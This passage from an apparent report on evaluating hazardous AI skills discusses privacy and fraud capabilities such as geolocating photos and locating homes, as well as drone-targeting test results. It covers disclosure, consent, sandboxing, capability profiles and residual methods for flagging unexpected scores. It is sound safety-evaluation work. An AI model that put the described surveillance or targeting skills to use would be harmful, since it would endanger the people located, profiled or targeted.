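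Keeping results secret also makes them hard to check. Readers can see the faults in the riddle, the pyramid and the mismatched answers only because Lu and colleagues printed the questions and answers. If a developer announces that its model can tell when homes are empty but releases no examples, outsiders can't tell whether it has found a real danger or another faulty example like the zebra puzzle. A small group of independent reviewers could examine the full results in confidence and publish their opinion of the evidence.

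Withholding the prompt protects people only if the prompt is hard to invent. The prompt for locating a photograph is little more than the name of the skill, so announcing the discovery also reveals the method. Delaying the announcement can give a developer time to add a safeguard, but delay makes little sense for a downloadable model, where potential victims gain more from a warning. In the restaurant example, reviewers could protect themselves by posting at irregular times and leaving out the day of the visit.

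### Testing on real people

Tests on synthetic people can't show whether a skill works in real life, so researchers will eventually want volunteers. Open-ended searches make informed consent unusually difficult, because nobody can tell the volunteers in advance what a model might infer about them. A woman who shares her restaurant reviews for a study of dining habits may not expect a model to conclude that she is pregnant or having an affair. The reviews may also mention her sister, who hasn't consented to the study.

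Researchers should therefore run the open-ended part only on synthetic people, and bring in volunteers once the researchers can name the skill. The woman can then decide whether she wants a model to guess when her home is empty. The researchers could remove other people's details before the test, check the guesses with her and delete them afterwards. Using public reviews without permission would create a file of real addresses that a burglar would want.

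Lu and colleagues ran their generated code in isolated containers without unauthorised network access, mainly to stop it from doing damage. The same precaution would keep a search for personal harms from looking up real people by accident. But it would prevent a test of online research unless the team built a small imitation web with profiles, local news pages and old forum posts for its invented residents. The imitation would need many irrelevant pages and several people with the same name to be realistic.

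## How can an uneven capability profile be tracked?

Once a user or an automated search finds a hazardous skill, evaluators can test every later model for it. Over time the results form a capability profile, a record of a model's scores on many separate skills. An overall score is easier to publish and compare, but two models with the same overall score can be dangerous in different ways.

Anthropic's September 2026 results for two of its models show how uneven a profile can be:

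| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Locating photographs, median error | 181 km | 37 km |
| Locating homes from tweets, median error | 21.7 km | 20.1 km |
| Steering a simulated drone into a vehicle, hits in 540 launches | 20% | 13% |
| Dropping a payload within 5 m of a weaving target in gusting wind | 28% | 4% |
| Dropping a payload within 5 m of a camouflaged, zigzagging car | 44% | 53% |

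If a regulator ranked the five models that took both the photograph test and the vehicle test by their average rank on the two, Mythos Preview would come first and Opus 5 second. Restricting only Mythos Preview would leave the model that writes the best drone-steering software available to everyone.

The two skills seem to depend on different strengths. The Mythos models' better vision and wider knowledge help with photographs, while careful working habits helped Opus 5 with drones. Opus 5 changed about 9% of its code between launches, compared with 25% for Mythos Preview, and it was the only model to write a small physics simulation to check its software before using up a launch.

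Small gaps in a profile may be due to chance. The hit rates of 20% and 13% correspond to about 108 and 70 hits, so that difference is fairly reliable, although each group of 12 launches used successive versions of the same software and so provides less evidence than 12 independent trials would. The 44% and 53% come from far fewer flights, and a second test might well reverse their order.

### What a single index measures

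Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. With α = 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it 12%. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks.

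The formula gives each model one number, so a model better at mathematics must also be better at everything else. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't work this way, and chose the assumption for simplicity. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low score despite being very capable in its own field. A small model trained only to locate photographs could therefore sit near the bottom of the index.

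Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have mostly done better on software, and worse on mathematics, than their general scores suggest. There is no such index for privacy or fraud. GeoBench, one of the 38 benchmarks in the paper, may involve a location skill, judging by its name, but Ho and colleagues describe it only as multimodal, meaning that it uses more than text.

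The cybersecurity index could serve as a template for an index of skill at finding and profiling people. It includes many tests that aren't part of the general index, and Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks in a field to calculate an index for it. Researchers have already published benchmarks for identifying where a photograph was taken and for inferring personal facts, so somebody could build the new index once enough models have been tested on them.

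### Profiles of general abilities

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales that apply to both tasks and models, including logical reasoning, everyday knowledge and modelling other people's minds. GPT-4o rated how much each of 16,108 existing test questions demands on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher.

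An ability defined this way doesn't depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B averaged 62% on the questions that mainly required natural science and had an ability of 4.3 in that area. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would have lowered the average to below 40% but left the ability at 4.3.

Naming the city in the post about the Glasgow subway might demand level 4 in everyday knowledge and level 2 in logical reasoning (these ratings are invented). Two models could both average 4 across these abilities, but one with 5 in knowledge and 3 in reasoning would probably succeed, while one with 3 in knowledge and 5 in reasoning would probably fail.

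Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict which questions 15 models would get right. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the program rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 84% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The program's accuracy fell to 75% on benchmarks unlike any it had trained on. Its predictions are useful for choosing which hazards to test first, but they aren't accurate enough to replace the tests.

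None of the 18 scales measures a privacy or fraud skill. They cover only text, so they can't describe the task of working out where a photograph was taken. Few of the questions demand much skill at expressing ideas or modelling other people's minds, both of which a romance scammer uses constantly. Zhou and colleagues say others can add scales, including ones for safety.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with a well-educated adult. It scores them on ten cognitive abilities from a theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

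Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised know-how, and their list of abilities includes no privacy or fraud skills. Full marks also mean roughly human-level performance, so this kind of profile cannot show how far a model exceeds people. That matters for skills such as recognising an author from 125 words, which few people could do.

| Method | What each entry records | Privacy or fraud skills |
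|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | One capability level fitted to many benchmarks | None as a separate index; GeoBench may involve location |
| Zhou and colleagues' scales | The level of demand a model meets half the time | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities | Performance relative to a well-educated adult | None |
| Anthropic's September tests | Performance on a specific task | Locating people and linking their accounts; no fraud |

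### How far does one general factor explain the scores?

A profile would be unnecessary if a model's general capability determined all its other scores. Researchers test whether it does by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. An early result came from a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, summarised in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Later results come from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

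| Study | Models | Tests | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu (some models appear in several settings) | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a share of almost 70%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half, and also finds a second, much weaker factor that separates Claude models from the rest.

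Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. From five well-chosen benchmarks, they could predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. These results would let developers skip many tests, but the researchers caution that a predictable score doesn't make a benchmark unnecessary, since running it can still show where a model fails.

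A single factor can explain a high percentage of the variation in test scores and still fail to predict a hazardous skill. Suppose scores on 49 of 50 tests rise and fall together perfectly, and scores on the fiftieth are unrelated to them. One factor then explains 98% of the total variation but none of the variation in the fiftieth test. Privacy and fraud skills are almost entirely missing from the benchmarks in these studies, so nobody knows whether they vary with other skills, like the 49 tests, or separately, like the fiftieth.

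Even when a skill follows the general factor quite closely, a model can score far from its prediction. If the factor explains 80% of the variation in a skill, and models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 20 × √0.2, or about 9 points. If the deviations are normally distributed, about one model in 45 would score at least 18 points above its prediction. A median error of 3.93 points is a poor guide to such cases, because half of the errors are larger and some may be much larger.

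Comparing models from different periods also inflates the general factor, because newer models score higher on nearly every test, which makes the tests appear to move together. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the leading factor's share of the variation the tests have in common fell by about 15 percentage points. Krakauer found that one factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% among those released after September 2024. The second group contains only four models, so the decline is a hint at most. Still, the general factor is weaker among models released around the same time, and those are the comparisons evaluators mostly need to make.

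Anthropic's results are consistent with this. Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 came last in both the photograph test and the vehicle test, where their hit rates were 1.6% and 0.7%. General capability separates these two from the three stronger models, but it doesn't predict which of the three will lead at a given task.

Some evidence points further towards separate skills. *DEPART* (2026) analysed tests in many languages and measured how far each model's result on a benchmark departed from what its overall level would suggest. In one group of tests, the typical departure was about 12 points, twice the typical gap between a model and the average model. Zhu also found that several factors predicted results on an unseen benchmark slightly better than a single factor did, although the advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

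Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. One deep ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. If the first explanation is right, hazardous skills should rise with the index. If the second is right, a skill that no customer pays for could lag behind, or it could jump when a developer trains a related skill, as the ability to work out where a photograph was taken seems to have done when vision improved. Epoch AI suggests testing whether an unusual skill follows the general factor. Privacy-invading skills would be a good choice, since few developers are likely to train for them directly.

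### Flagging scores that beat their predictions

A developer can use the general factor to find its own exceptions. Statisticians call the gap between an actual and a predicted value a residual, and a residual method for hazardous skills would have four steps:

1. Give the same skill test to several past models.
2. Fit a line that predicts the test score from each model's general capability. The measure of general capability should leave out this test, because otherwise an exceptional score would raise its own prediction.
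3. Read off the predicted score for the new model.
4. Send any score far above the prediction to experts for review.

All figures in the following illustration are invented. The skill is matching anonymous reviews to their authors. Models A to E are past models, and model F is new.

| Model | General capability | Correct matches | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
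| B | 135 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| C | 140 | 21% | 20% | +1 |
| D | 145 | 23% | 25% | −2 |
| E | 150 | 31% | 30% | +1 |
| F | 152 | 48% | 32% | +16 |

The line that best fits models A to E is:

predicted score = general capability − 120

A line fitted to only five models is imprecise. The standard formula gives F a 95% range of about 26% to 38%, centered on 32%, but F scored 48%, well above that range. Judged by general score, F is a minor upgrade on E, so a developer who compared only those scores might have skipped detailed testing.

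A straight line fitted to raw scores would eventually predict more than 100%, so evaluators should convert each score *p* to ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) before fitting. A team that tracked 200 skills and flagged every score above its 95% range would also flag about five by chance for each new model. Repeating the test on new cases would remove most of these false alarms.

Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores in this way to see what different developers' models were good at. The predictions were accurate for benchmarks with plenty of data, but on GeoBench, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. If GeoBench does involve working out where pictures were taken, Gemini models may have done well because they are better with images in general. Comparing the models on a harmless image test would help a reviewer check this.

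The method flags scores that are unexpected given a model's general capability, so it can miss a dangerous skill that was expected. Model E matches 31% of reviews to their authors, but the method doesn't flag it because its general capability predicts about that score. If every developer's models gain a hazardous skill at the same steady rate, the method will never flag any of them. Evaluators therefore also need to set a fixed level for each skill and review any model that scores above it, even if they expected that score.

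### Keeping the scores comparable

A test can become too easy to reveal an outlier. If models A to E had all scored between 96% and 99%, F could have beaten them by only a few points, however good it was. Anthropic's simplest payload test is now too easy in this way, because Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 landed essentially every drop on a stationary target. Tests that every model fails, such as steering into the camouflaged vehicle, can't yet distinguish between the models either. A skill test should include easy and hard cases, and evaluators need to add harder ones before the best models approach the maximum score.

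Changes to prompts and tools can look like changes in skill. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that a score can vary by 1 to 3 points between identical runs, and by more than 5 points when the surrounding software changes. In the illustration, suppose F is an ordinary model that would have scored 32%, but the team tests it with a new search tool that adds 8 points. Its score of 40% falls outside the predicted range and triggers a false alarm. Models also use the same tool differently. In Anthropic's test with tweets, Kimi K3 chose to use search for 57% of the users, while the Claude models did so for more than 99%.

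Refusals can hide an outlier completely. If F declined a third of the requests and the team counted each refusal as a failure, its score would drop from 48% to the predicted 32%. Evaluators should report refusals separately and, where they can, test a version of the model with fewer restrictions. Otherwise a later model that refuses less will seem to have gained a skill that F already had.

The best protection against changed prompts and tools is to rerun the past models whenever the test changes. If the new search tool had also added 8 points to the scores of models A to E, the line would have risen by 8 points and F would not have stood out. Rerunning Anthropic's full photograph test on five old models would take 30,000 answers, but a fixed sample of a few hundred photographs would be enough to detect a jump as large as F's. The general scores need updating too, because Epoch AI recalculates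 its whole index when new results arrive, which can slightly shift old models' values.

Evaluators can regrade an old model's saved answers if only the grading has changed. If the prompt or the tools have changed, they need to run the old model again, which is a problem if the developer has withdrawn it.
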